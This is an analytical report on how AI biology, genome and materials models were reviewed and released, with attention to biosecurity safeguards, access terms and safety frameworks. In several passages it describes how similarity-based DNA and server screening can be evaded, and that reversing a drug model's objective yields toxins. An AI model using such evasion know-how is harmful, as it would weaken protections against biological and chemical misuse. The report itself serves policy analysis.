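For AlphaFold 3's first six months, people outside Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs could generally use it only through AlphaFold Server, a free website for non-commercial research. Users could run ten predictions a day at first, and soon 20. They had to choose small molecules from a fixed list, so they couldn't enter a new drug candidate.

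The server also refused to model a small number of viral proteins. Griffin and colleagues described this as a trial of screening for AI biology tools. They said the company would try to limit false positives and hoped to share what it learned. The idea came from DNA synthesis, where companies check customers' orders against lists of dangerous sequences.

The block is still narrow. EMBL-EBI's *A step-by-step guide to generating predictions with AlphaFold Server*, online in June 2026, warns that a job may fail if the sequence is "highly similar" to one from a virus on a restricted list. (EMBL-EBI is the European institute that runs the AlphaFold database with Google DeepMind.) Fewer than one job in a thousand fails for any reason, including technical faults, so the block can't be hindering many researchers. The failure rate doesn't show whether the block has ever stopped anyone dangerous.

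There are good reasons to keep the list short. People developing vaccines or antibodies need the structures of viral proteins, and a broad block would mostly stop them. EMBL-EBI has since added a large collection of predicted viral structures to the public database. In its *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets*, the virologist Joe Grove calls the collection "an invaluable stockpile of molecular knowledge" for tackling viral threats. It is unclear whether the collection includes any of the restricted proteins.

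Screening by similarity can also miss dangerous sequences. AI News reports that Google DeepMind itself now says AI can help design DNA that works like a dangerous pathogen's but looks different enough to get past existing screens for DNA orders. The server's block would presumably have the same gap. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue more generally that filters on a biology model's inputs or outputs are a poor fit for biology, because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence does, and that developers should check the users instead.

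The trial's results would be useful evidence on this, but Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published any. The obvious place for them was *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), the company's July statement on its biosecurity work with Isomorphic Labs. The statement covers tests of Gemini and a plan to watermark AI-generated DNA sequences, but not what the companies learned from more than two years of screening on the server.

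A report now looks less likely. In August 2026, Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reported that Google DeepMind had dissolved the team, that many of the moves were more than a year old, and that the server and database remain available. Jumper announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic. Someone else at the company may well have the data, but it isn't obvious who would be responsible for writing it up.

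### Did Google DeepMind restrict access for safety?

Google DeepMind gave a commercial reason for withholding AlphaFold 3's code. The idea that it did so for biosecurity reasons seems to come largely from a remark by the editor of *Nature*.

Kohli, then Google DeepMind's head of AI science, explained the restrictions to *Nature*'s news team at launch, saying the company wanted to give scientists access without "compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery", as The Decoder quotes him. The restrictions fit this explanation well, since a drug company needs to test its own new molecules, many at once and for profit, and the server ruled out all of that.

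The absence of code caused an immediate row. Wankowicz and nine other scientists wrote to *Nature* that the paper's claims were impossible to check properly. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The journal had published pseudocode, an outline of the method in something between English and a programming language, but Wankowicz and colleagues expected that turning this into working software would take months. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the end of May. It is about reproducibility and fairness between companies and universities, and doesn't discuss biosecurity.

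*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, then responded in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). Skipper said that when the journal decides whether authors must share data and code, "we reflect on many different factors, including the potential implications for biosecurity". In such cases, Skipper added, the journal works with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode. Skipper was describing a general policy and didn't say that biosecurity was why AlphaFold 3's code was missing, though a reader could easily infer this because AlphaFold 3 had come out with pseudocode.

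Johnson (2024), in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, looked for a statement from Google DeepMind that would support the safety explanation and found none. The closest was a line in the press release about consulting 50 experts. Johnson, a doctoral student who works on computational protein engineering, compared this with the release of AlphaMissense, a Google DeepMind model that helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases. In 2023, the company published that model's source code but held back parts of the model, and it gave safety as the reason, saying in the paper that this was to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications".

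If AlphaFold 3 added no material risk over existing tools, as the company's own review concluded, there was little safety reason to keep the code from a peer reviewer. Within days of the protest, Kohli and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic Labs said they were working on releasing the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. A company seriously worried about misuse would probably have wanted to see the results of the screening trial first.

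The limits still had some safety benefit, because a cap on daily predictions slows down malicious users as well as legitimate ones, and running the model on a server lets the company see what people submit. But these benefits were side effects of a commercial decision, so the company had no safety reason to keep the limits once the commercial case for them weakened.

### The terms for the weights

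Google DeepMind released the code on November 11, 2024, and began giving the weights to approved academics and other non-commercial users. Google DeepMind's *Known Issues* page for the software confirms that this is the same model that runs on the server. These users had far fewer limits on what they could do with it.

| | AlphaFold Server | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible users | Anyone doing non-commercial work | People at non-commercial organizations, if Google approves |
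| Number of predictions | 10 a day at launch, then 20 | As many as the user's computers can handle |
| Small molecules | A fixed list | Any the user enters |
| Restricted viral proteins | The server refuses them | No block that Google can enforce |
| Can Google see the inputs? | Yes | No |

The last two rows matter most for biosecurity. Even if Google DeepMind had put the viral block into the downloadable software, a user with the code could have deleted it. The weight release therefore gave approved users a way around the only safeguard the company had introduced specifically because of misuse.

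Instead, applicants fill out Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form with their name, email address, country, organization and a link to the organization's website. Google decides at its "sole discretion" and aims to reply in two or three business days. Boston University tells its researchers that the only question on the second page is whether they plan to share the weights with colleagues. Applicants don't have to say what they want to study or whether they have worked with pathogens.

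The form screens applicants by commercial status. Universities, charities, journalists and government bodies are all eligible, but a startup developing a cancer drug is not. This is an odd way to screen people if the concern is biological weapons, since governments ran the largest past biological weapons programs. Google can still reject a government laboratory that worries it, and asking for the applicant's country helps with that, but the published criteria don't require Google to check whether an applicant raises such concerns.

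Other terms do help with security. Each copy of the weights contains a unique identifier, so Google may be able to trace a leaked file to the person who requested it. Users may not pass the weights outside their organization, and in its *AlphaFold 3* guide, the University of Hong Kong tells every user there to request a personal copy. A separate policy lists prohibited uses, but Google has no direct way to see whether someone is breaking it on their own computer. The most specific ban in the form, on training similar structure predictors on AlphaFold 3's output, is commercial too.

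An access policy built around biosecurity would look different. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiers of access to make illegitimate use less likely and give developers a basis for overseeing use of their tools. Feldman and colleagues suggest three tiers of user checks, modeled on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. Google DeepMind already had much of what such a policy needs, including a form, an approval step and records of who had downloaded what. Adding a few questions would have made this process a modest biosecurity check.

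Google DeepMind has since loosened the terms for the code but not for the weights. It first released the code under a license that prohibited commercial use. By June 2026, its *AlphaFold 3* code page listed the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use, but users still had to get the weights directly from Google. The code runs a trained model and doesn't train a new one, so a company can't do much with the code without the weights.

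### How quickly others caught up

The restrictions on AlphaFold 3 were useful only briefly, because other groups soon built similar models. Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University had started on a reproduction within weeks of the announcement, working from the pseudocode. Chai Discovery, a startup, released Chai-1 in September 2024, four months after AlphaFold 3 appeared and two months before Google DeepMind released its weights. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released Boltz-1 in November, about a week after the AlphaFold 3 weights came out. Chai Discovery and the MIT group both reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's, and anyone could download their models without applying to Google. The license for Boltz-1 also allowed commercial use.

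These models have kept improving. Scientific American's "An AlphaFold 4", from February 2026, says models designed like AlphaFold 3 "have come close to fully matching its performance". Boltz-2, from 2025, can also predict how strongly a potential drug binds to its target, which is important in drug development.

From late 2024, someone who wanted to model a protein on the server's restricted list could use Chai-1 or Boltz-1 instead of AlphaFold 3. Stricter terms for AlphaFold 3 would therefore have done little to prevent misuse unless the developers of Chai-1 and Boltz-1 had adopted them too. The ban on commercial use also lost much of its purpose, since a drug company could use Boltz-1 for free.

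Defenders of the review could argue that if a startup and a university group could build something similar within months, releasing AlphaFold 3 probably didn't add much risk for long. I think this argument is broadly right about the weights but weaker about the whole release, because the copies drew on the method that Google DeepMind had published. The server limits didn't slow the copying. Reviewers who took replication seriously would have asked what the paper would make possible, and Griffin and colleagues don't discuss this.

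In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs published a 27-page report on its next system, a drug-discovery engine called IsoDDE. The report showed strong results but gave very little detail on how the system works. AlQuraishi called IsoDDE a major advance but told *Nature* that "we know nothing of the details". Gabriele Corso, one of the developers of Boltz-2, still expected to be able to match it. Keeping the method secret probably delays others from matching a system longer than keeping the weights secret does, but Isomorphic's reasons are commercial, and secrecy also makes outside review much harder.

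### The framework and the weight release

In principle, Google DeepMind could have tested AlphaFold 3 against the thresholds in its safety framework before releasing the weights. The framework didn't exist when the company launched the server, but it had been public for almost six months when the weights were released, and biosecurity was one of its four original risk areas.

No public document shows that Google DeepMind assessed AlphaFold 3 under its Frontier Safety Framework. The company doesn't mention the framework on the form for requesting the weights or on the main page for the code, and it doesn't seem to have published a second biosecurity paper for the weights. Dragan and colleagues didn't mention AlphaFold when they introduced the framework, and they expected to have it fully in place by early 2025, after the weights were released. They also described the severe risks it addresses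 as "beyond the reach of present-day models". If the company believed that, it would have seen little point in formally assessing AlphaFold 3.

Griffin and colleagues described safeguards for a server launch, and Google DeepMind promised to release the weights only after the scientists' protest. Releasing the weights is a different decision, because the company can't take them back. Google DeepMind may still have thought that the May review covered the weights, since Griffin and colleagues concluded that the model could be safely released, without limiting this to the server, and the tools they compared it with were readily available.

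Google DeepMind has come closest to linking AlphaFold with the framework in its July 2026 statement on bioresilience, which describes the program as aligned with the framework's "rigorous evaluation protocols". But the statement's example of a model that needs safeguards is Gemini, and AlphaFold appears as a tool for making vaccines and other defenses. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that the framework treats access for trusted researchers and governments as a "low-risk" restricted release. The company could perhaps have put the AlphaFold 3 weights in this category, but there's no sign that it has, and a form open to almost any university researcher is a loose version of trusted access.

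A framework assessment in November 2024 would very likely have cleared the weights for release, because AlphaFold 3 can do little without an expert and a laboratory. But the company would have had to decide how much biological capability was too much for a downloadable model, and that decision would have been useful when it later released the weights of AlphaGenome.

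## What review did other protein, genome and materials models receive?

Google DeepMind took precautions with some of its other biology models, but it doesn't appear to have published a risk assessment for any of them. It withheld the weights of AlphaMissense and AlphaProteo, but later offered AlphaGenome's to any non-commercial user who accepts the terms online. Evo 2 has the fullest public account of safety testing, but the nonprofit that led the project isn't among the companies with a safety framework. Microsoft and Meta have mostly let anyone download their protein and materials models.

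### Six questions about each release

The table compares the models on the same questions. A hazard test checks whether a model can do something dangerous, unlike the accuracy tests that every developer reports. "None found" means there is no public sign of a step, although the developer may have taken it privately. "Unclear" means there is too little evidence to say even that there is no public sign.

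| Model | Did outside experts advise on risk? | Published risk assessment? | Reported hazard tests? | Training data left out for safety? | Who can get the weights? | Safety framework cited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMissense (Google DeepMind, 2023) | None found | None found | None found | None found | No public release | Predates the company's framework |
| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, 2024) | More than 50 since 2020 | Summary only | None found | None found | Non-commercial users whom Google approves | None found |
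| AlphaProteo (Google DeepMind, 2024) | Yes, number not given | None found | None found | None found | No public release | None found |
| AlphaGenome (Google DeepMind, 2025) | None found | None found | None found | None found | Non-commercial users who accept the terms | None found |
| IsoDDE (Isomorphic Labs, 2026) | None found | None found | None found | Unclear | No outside access | None found |
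| Evo 2 (Arc Institute with NVIDIA, 2025) | One named adviser | Brief account | Yes | Yes, many viruses | Anyone | Unclear |
| ESM-2 (Meta, 2022) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Anyone | Predates the company's framework |
| EvoDiff (Microsoft, 2023) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Anyone | Predates the company's framework |
| BioEmu (Microsoft, 2025) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Anyone | Unclear |
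| GNoME (Google DeepMind, 2023) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No public release | Predates the company's framework |
| MatterGen (Microsoft, 2025) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Anyone | Predates the company's framework |
| UMA (Meta, 2025) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Users who accept the license | Unclear |

The weights column is the easiest to fill in, because developers have to tell people how to get a model but not how they decided to release it.

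### The two models Google DeepMind held back

AlphaMissense predicts whether changing a single amino acid in a human protein is likely to cause disease. Google DeepMind announced it in September 2023 and released the model's code and its predictions for all 71 million possible changes of this kind (*A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases*, 2023). It didn't release the trained weights, which a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists under "What we don't provide".

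As Johnson pointed out, Google DeepMind said it withheld the weights to prevent unsafe uses. Withholding them makes sense on those grounds, because the published predictions still give most of the intended users what they need. The predictions cover human proteins, so a doctor can look up a patient's mutation. Someone who wanted predictions for a different organism, such as a virus, would need the model itself.

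The company may also have had a commercial motive, since it at first allowed only non-commercial use of the predictions. It dropped that restriction in March 2024 without releasing the weights. That change fits the safety explanation a little better, though a company can make a model's predictions free to use and still have commercial reasons to keep the model private. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published its reasoning in more detail, such as which uses it thought unsafe or whether anyone outside the company agreed.

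The case for caution was clearer for AlphaProteo, a biological design tool that creates proteins that stick to a chosen target. Google DeepMind said in *AlphaProteo generates novel proteins for biology and health research* (2024) that it was working with outside experts "to inform our phased approach to sharing this work". It was also contributing to a forum on AI and biology run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The company didn't name the experts or say what they had recommended.

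It also didn't explain what the phases were. It had plans for a "responsible and more comprehensive protein design offering for the community", but more than two years later there is no public release. Three research groups at the Francis Crick Institute in London tested some of the designed proteins in the laboratory, but that doesn't require access to the model that designed them. It isn't clear which outside researchers, if any, have been able to enter their own targets.

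The tests Google DeepMind reported for AlphaProteo all measured whether its designs worked. The model produced successful binders for seven of eight targets, two of them viral proteins, and the Crick groups found that some designs stopped the virus that causes COVID-19 from infecting cells. These results are good evidence that AlphaProteo is useful for defense, but they don't show whether it could also design something harmful, or how much harder that would be.

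Withholding AlphaProteo was nonetheless a much stronger safeguard than anything the company did for AlphaFold 3. It is hard to know how much safety influenced the decision, because the same announcement said the company was exploring uses of AlphaProteo in drug design at Isomorphic Labs, its sister company. That would be a commercial reason to keep the model private even if it were safe.

The protection has also weakened over time. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reports that the University of Washington open-sourced RFdiffusion3, a protein-design tool about ten times faster than its predecessor, in December 2025. In May 2026, Biohub released open models that can also design protein binders. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) describes laboratory-tested designs against five targets in cancer and immunology, the kind of result Google DeepMind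 reported for AlphaProteo. Someone who wants to design a protein binder no longer needs AlphaProteo, although it may still be better for some targets.

### AlphaGenome's route from interface to download

AlphaGenome is the most useful test of Google DeepMind's practice because the company released it in two stages, first the API and then the weights, after its safety framework took effect. By the time the company released the weights on January 28, 2026, more than 3,000 scientists were using the API and sending about a million requests a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026).

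A staged release can be a safeguard because it gives the developer time to study how people use the model, look for worrying requests and change its plans. Google DeepMind had seven months between its two stages. Avsec and Latysheva had already said in June that the company was "planning to release the model in the future", without making this depend on what it learned. The company asked researchers for feedback to improve the model, but it doesn't appear to have published any findings about misuse.

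The announcement doesn't describe a risk assessment. It mentions working with external experts, but the aim was to make sure that the model "benefits as many people as possible". The model's Hugging Face page has a long section on accuracy and a shorter one on limitations, such as trouble with the effects of very distant stretches of DNA, but neither covers biosecurity. The company's *Nature* paper, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, discusses the model's limitations and future uses but not misuse.

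AlphaGenome arguably didn't need much of a review. Its developer trained it on human and mouse data, and it predicts what a piece of DNA does inside human and mouse cells. It can't predict whether a virus would spread more easily, and someone who wanted to make a pathogen more dangerous would probably get little from it. An expert could have reached this conclusion in an afternoon, and the developer could then have published a page explaining it with little effort.

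*Protein Set Transformer* introduces a model for studying viruses, a subject closer to the usual biosecurity worries, and gives reasons for considering the risk low that a skeptical reader could dispute. Only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans, only 1% infect any mammal, and the model didn't learn which hosts the viruses infect.

The case for a written assessment is stronger because AlphaGenome is also meant to help design DNA. In the *Nature* paper, its developers suggest using it alongside models that generate DNA, such as Evo 2, to predict what the new DNA would do. The Arc Institute has already done something similar with Enformer, an older Google DeepMind model that AlphaGenome builds on. It combined Evo 2 with Enformer and other predictors to design DNA that would be accessible to a cell's machinery in a chosen pattern, and laboratory tests in mouse cells closely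 matched the predictions. That work was harmless, but because predictors can be combined with generative models in this way, an assessment of AlphaGenome by itself is less complete than it might seem.

#### The terms of use

Google DeepMind imposed fewer controls on AlphaGenome's weights than on AlphaFold 3's. People can start using AlphaGenome as soon as they accept the terms. The *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) lets them share the weights with other non-commercial organizations, which AlphaFold 3's terms forbid. They can also adapt the model to their own data if the adapted version stays under the same terms.

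Most of the restrictions on AlphaGenome's weights are commercial. Companies can't use the weights, even for non-commercial research, and nobody may share them with a company except indirectly, for example through a scientific publication. Google also excludes residents of countries under US embargo. The terms ban "dangerous, illegal or malicious activities", but the examples are giving instructions for making illegal substances and getting around safety filters. AlphaGenome can't give instructions, and there is no sign that the downloadable version has any safety filters. Google seems to have borrowed the clause from its chatbot terms.

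Google can end a user's right to use the model and require them to delete it, but as with AlphaFold 3, it has no obvious way to check what happens on the user's computer.

Google DeepMind also published almost all of the training data. It left out only the data from GTEx, a large study of gene activity in human tissues, "due to licensing restrictions" rather than for safety reasons.

AlphaMissense and AlphaGenome both predict the effects of mutations, AlphaMissense in the 2% of the genome that codes for proteins and AlphaGenome mainly in the rest. Google DeepMind thought AlphaMissense was unsafe to release in full, but it released AlphaGenome. There may well be a good reason for the difference, since people could use AlphaMissense to study proteins from any organism, while AlphaGenome is limited to humans and mice. But outsiders have to guess at the reason, and they can't tell whether the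 company applied the same standard to both models or changed its standard between 2023 and 2026.

### Isomorphic Labs' private drug-design engine

Isomorphic Labs hasn't let outsiders use IsoDDE, the drug-design engine it announced in February 2026. The company says the system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest group of proteins and small molecules in one benchmark (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). It can also predict how strongly a molecule will bind and find places on a protein where a drug might attach. The company's scientists use it every day.

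The announcement doesn't mention a safety review, outside experts or any test for misuse. That would be more surprising for a public release, since a company that shares nothing with outsiders has fewer people to reassure. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the company's president, Max Jaderberg, said its models were "profoundly different" from other efforts, and the company had no plans to reveal how they work. It has drug-development deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis, and has built versions of IsoDDE for its work with partners.

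No published safety framework clearly binds Isomorphic Labs. METR's list includes no framework from the company, and it didn't sign the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't name Isomorphic among the companies it covers. Even if it did, Isomorphic's IsoDDE wouldn't count as a frontier model, because it has no general reasoning ability. The two companies' joint program on biological threats doesn't commit Isomorphic to testing its models against Google DeepMind's thresholds.

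Keeping IsoDDE private is a strong safeguard against misuse by strangers. The remaining risks come from insiders, thieves, and partners with access to parts of the system. These groups are much smaller than everyone with an internet connection, but the company hasn't published how it manages these risks.

The downside is that outsiders can't check what the system can do. Teran notes that limiting access to private biology tools may prevent some misuse while reducing "visibility into the capabilities of those models". Private training data makes checking harder. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that the choice of data shapes what a biology model can do, so outsiders can't easily evaluate a model if they don't know what data it was trained on. Isomorphic's data strategy includes public data, synthetic data and sources it hopes to license, and its partners' versions use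 other sources as well. A government that wanted to know whether IsoDDE posed a chemical or biological risk would have to ask the company.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The developers of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, did more visible safety work than Google DeepMind did for AlphaGenome. They included NVIDIA scientists, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). NVIDIA also gave the team access to its cloud platform, where they trained the largest version of the model on 2,048 NVIDIA processors. The company then distributed the model through BioNeMo, its software platform for biology, and announced that "scientists everywhere" could now use it (Costa, *Massive Foundation Model for Biomolecular Sciences Now Available via NVIDIA BioNeMo*).

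The developers' main safeguard was to leave out of the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, which include people, farm animals and crops. They kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria and which doctors hope to use against antibiotic-resistant infections.

Evo 2 does badly on human viruses because it hasn't learned about them. SynBioBeta's *Evo2* reported that the developers had also programmed the system not to give productive answers about dangerous agents, which makes it sound as if Evo 2 can refuse requests. Chan and colleagues explain that biological foundation models can't recognize a user's intent or refuse anything, so safety depends mostly on controls outside the model.

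Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an update marking the model's publication in *Nature*, reports that the exclusions made the model worse at modeling human viruses and at making predictions about them. The developers also red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to get dangerous output from it, and found that the sequences it wrote for disease-causing viral proteins were "effectively random". Evo 2 is the only release in the table with a clearly reported hazard test.

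Carter and Butchello note that a tool that predicts how deadly a new virus is, or how easily it spreads, could guide vaccine development but could also help someone design a worse variant. A model trained without data on human viruses is bad at both. Evo 2's developers presumably decided that the exclusion was worth the loss to vaccine research, which was probably modest because other tools exist for that work.

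Excluding data also has limits as a safeguard for a model that anyone can download. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) concludes that policymakers and developers shouldn't treat current ways of excluding data as robust protection. The Arc Institute says biosafety will need further work as these models become more capable.

These models are already fairly capable. The institute and its collaborators used a version of Evo 2 tuned for bacteriophages to design complete phage genomes, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked. The model's code had more than 88,000 downloads in its first year, and the weights more than 100,000 from Hugging Face. If a later study found that the exclusion was inadequate, nobody could recall those copies.

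Evo 2's developers asked Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, to guide the model's responsible use. Google DeepMind consulted 50 experts about AlphaFold, but because Hernandez-Boussard's name is public, anyone who wants to know how Evo 2's developers reached their decision can ask.

It is unclear whether NVIDIA applied its safety framework to Evo 2. The company published the framework in February 2025, the same month the model came out, and the framework's scoring method could in principle handle a DNA model. NVIDIA lists the excluded viruses under "Safety" in a comparison of Evo 2 with its predecessor, which shows that the company saw the exclusion as a safety measure but not that anyone scored the model.

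Part of the difficulty is that nobody has clear responsibility for a joint project. The Arc Institute, which led the work, has no framework on METR's list. NVIDIA does, but could reasonably regard Evo 2 as another organization's model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, worked on the model during a sabbatical and co-authored the *Nature* paper, but nobody would expect that to bring Evo 2 under OpenAI's framework. A partner can provide essential staff, computers and distribution without the model counting as its own under its safety policy.

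### Microsoft's and Meta's protein models

Microsoft has been much more open with its protein models than Google DeepMind. EvoDiff, from 2023, is a biological design tool that generates new protein sequences, and BioEmu predicts the range of shapes that a protein moves between. Microsoft released the weights of both under the MIT license, which allows commercial use and has no rules about misuse. EvoDiff came out before Microsoft had a framework. BioEmu and the framework both came out in early 2025, but whichever came first, Microsoft's general benchmarks wouldn't have flagged a model like BioEmu.

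Microsoft has controlled access to research materials when it thought the danger was high enough. Its researchers led a study which found that AI protein-design tools could rewrite known toxins so that the software that screens DNA orders missed some of them. They then worked with the screening companies on a fix. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company sorted the study's data and code into tiers by potential hazard and arranged for IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization, to manage access. An expert committee reviews each request, and approved users sign agreements before receiving anything.

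Microsoft handled the study's files far more carefully than it did the release of EvoDiff, which is defensible because the files include sequences chosen because screening might miss them, whereas EvoDiff is a general tool with many harmless uses. Microsoft also set up a process for declassifying material once the risk has fallen. Google DeepMind's terms for AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome include nothing similar. But Microsoft built this system for the results of one study, and there is no sign that it has considered whether any of its models belong in one of the tiers.

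In 2022, Meta released ESM-2, a model trained on a huge number of protein sequences, under the same MIT license. No developer had a safety framework then, and biosecurity reviews of AI models were rare. The ESM models have since moved to two other organizations in turn, and their access terms have changed each time.

The researchers who left Meta to found EvolutionaryScale were more cautious with their next model. *Protein Set Transformer* reports that they filtered viral sequences and select agents (pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates as serious threats) out of the training data for ESM3-open, the downloadable version of ESM3. The team then moved to Biohub, which released a new generation of ESM models in May 2026. Biohub (2026) describes them as an open "discovery engine" that can predict protein structures and design new binders. Scientific American's *New protein-folding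 AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* (2026) reports that the structure predictor, ESMFold2, is fully open source, with no limits on commercial use.

It is unclear whether Biohub kept the data filter. If it didn't, the team may have concluded that the risk was lower than they had feared, or the nonprofit may have had different priorities because it wants its models to be widely used. The model family began at a company with no policy, and is now more capable and at a nonprofit to which none of the companies' frameworks apply.

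### Materials and chemistry models

The danger from models that propose new materials or simulate molecules varies a lot with the type of chemistry involved. Most frameworks list chemical weapons among the severe risks they address, but some of these models may need review less than the biology models do.

Google DeepMind's GNoME, announced in November 2023, predicts which inorganic crystals should be stable. The company published the structures of hundreds of thousands of promising crystals but not the trained model. It handled AlphaMissense similarly, though there is no particular reason to think safety was the motive for GNoME. Microsoft, which has also been less restrictive than Google DeepMind in biology, released its crystal-design model, MatterGen, under the MIT license.

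Neither model seems especially relevant to chemical weapons. The best-known nerve agents are small organic molecules, which a model built for inorganic crystals cannot generate. A new crystal might be toxic or useful in some other kind of weapon, but someone would still have to make it, and making predicted materials is often the hardest step. A short assessment would probably have cleared both models.

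Meta's UMA is more relevant to chemical weapons. It predicts the energies of atoms and the forces between them, for organic molecules as well as crystals. Chemists can use it to simulate a reaction or check whether a molecule is stable, much faster than with traditional calculations. Part of its training data came from Open Molecules 2025, a public collection of more than 100 million such calculations that Meta and its partners released alongside UMA. UMA doesn't predict whether a molecule is poisonous, so it would be one small part of any attempt to develop a chemical weapon.

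Meta's license for UMA allows commercial use but restricts where and for what purposes people may use the model, including a ban on weapons work. Its terms are stricter than those of the ESM-2 and MatterGen licenses. Users must accept them on Hugging Face before downloading the weights. As with AlphaGenome, the ban gives Meta grounds to act against violators but does little to help detect them.

Drug-discovery models probably pose the greatest chemical risk, though people rarely discuss them in those terms. AlphaFold 3 predicts how small molecules fit into proteins, and IsoDDE also predicts how tightly they bind. A molecule that binds very tightly can be a medicine or a poison, depending on the protein. Researchers have shown that reversing the objective of another drug-discovery model produces toxic candidates. Yet the published summary of the AlphaFold 3 review focuses on biosecurity, and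 Isomorphic's announcement of IsoDDE doesn't discuss chemical misuse.

It is also unclear whether Microsoft or Meta assessed chemical hazards before releasing MatterGen and UMA. Any such assessment has had little influence on public debate, which is almost entirely about biology. Biologists may be right to worry more, since a pathogen, unlike a chemical, can spread. But the companies' frameworks cover both biological and chemical weapons, and the drug-discovery models are an obvious place to check for chemical weapons risks.

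### What explains the safeguards

Google DeepMind generally controls tools that design proteins more tightly than tools that only make predictions, as one would expect if developers chose safeguards according to risk. AlphaProteo, a design tool, is private, while AlphaGenome, a predictor, is available to download. AlphaMissense is an exception, because it is a predictor whose weights the company withheld.

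The pattern does not hold across companies, where who built a model is a better guide to who can get its weights than what the model does. EvoDiff, which designs proteins, is available to anyone. IsoDDE, which its owner plans to make money from, has the tightest access of any model in the table. Biohub gives away a binder-design system of the kind that Google DeepMind has kept private since 2024.

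Commercial interest explains much of the difference in access terms. Google DeepMind's non-commercial terms protect Isomorphic's business and leave government laboratories free to use the models. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to favor openness, because it sells the processors that biology models run on and benefits when more laboratories use Evo 2. Meta sells neither drugs nor materials, so it loses little by giving UMA away. Access terms can therefore differ widely between models with about the same risk, and they can change when a developer's business does.

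Habit also seems to matter, especially at Microsoft, which used the same license for a protein designer, a protein simulator and a crystal designer. Such licensing is normal in academic computer science, where researchers expect to be able to download and modify each other's models. The norm is good for most software, but it also means that a model can be released without anyone making a specific decision about misuse. The AlphaGenome terms, which include a clause about safety filters, suggest that something similar can happen at a more restrictive company.

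The data exclusions fit the risk explanation best. Leaving viruses out of Evo 2 and ESM3-open had no obvious commercial advantage, made the models worse at something researchers value, and targeted the pathogens that most worry biosecurity experts. The first Evo model had the same exclusion, so repeating it in Evo 2 may have been partly habit, but it began as a safety decision, and Evo 2's developers tested whether it still worked.

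Google DeepMind could do better with AlphaGenome 2, because it hasn't released the weights yet. Before it does, which can't be undone, it could write up what it learned from a year and a half of API use and explain why the weights are safe to release.

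## Does a framework apply when a general model is part of the system?

A framework is likely to apply to a biology model if the company trained it from one of its best general models. OpenAI assessed GPT-Rosalind-5.5 under its Preparedness Framework and published the results. It doesn't appear to have published an assessment of GPT-4b micro, which it trained from a much smaller model. Google doesn't appear to have published one for TxGemma or C2S-Scale, which are based on its open Gemma models.

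When a general model uses a separate scientific model as a tool, the framework covers only the general model. Testing the two together could reveal dangers in the scientific model, but the resulting safeguards would not restrict people who run the scientific model by itself.

### How OpenAI assessed GPT-Rosalind-5.5

OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5, then its flagship general model, on more life-sciences data. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 3, 2026) mostly covers what that extra training changed. OpenAI ran new tests in biology and chemistry, and it also found that the model was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. For AI self-improvement, it relied on its earlier assessment of GPT-5.5 because the new training data was unrelated to that risk.

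It treated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as "High" but not "Critical" for biological and chemical capability. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews safeguards under the framework, approved the release plan. The model therefore went through the whole process of tests, comparison with thresholds, safeguards and sign-off.

GPT-5.5 already had the "High" rating, which OpenAI first gave to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The scores in OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* suggest that the gains in ability were modest. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 27.5% on a medicinal chemistry test, compared with 25.1% for GPT-5.5, and 21.6% compared with 20.4% on long genomics analyses. The gap was wider on questions about real laboratory work, at 63.2% to 55.8%.

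The bigger change was that OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer sophisticated biology questions that GPT-5.5 sometimes refuses. OpenAI still trained it to refuse malicious requests whose answers would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. The Safety Advisory Group was therefore mostly deciding who should have access to abilities that GPT-5.5 largely had already.

### Two tests of protein and DNA design

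OpenAI used six biology and chemistry tests. Four cover laboratory knowledge, such as finding the mistake in a written procedure. The other two are closer to what a scientific model does.

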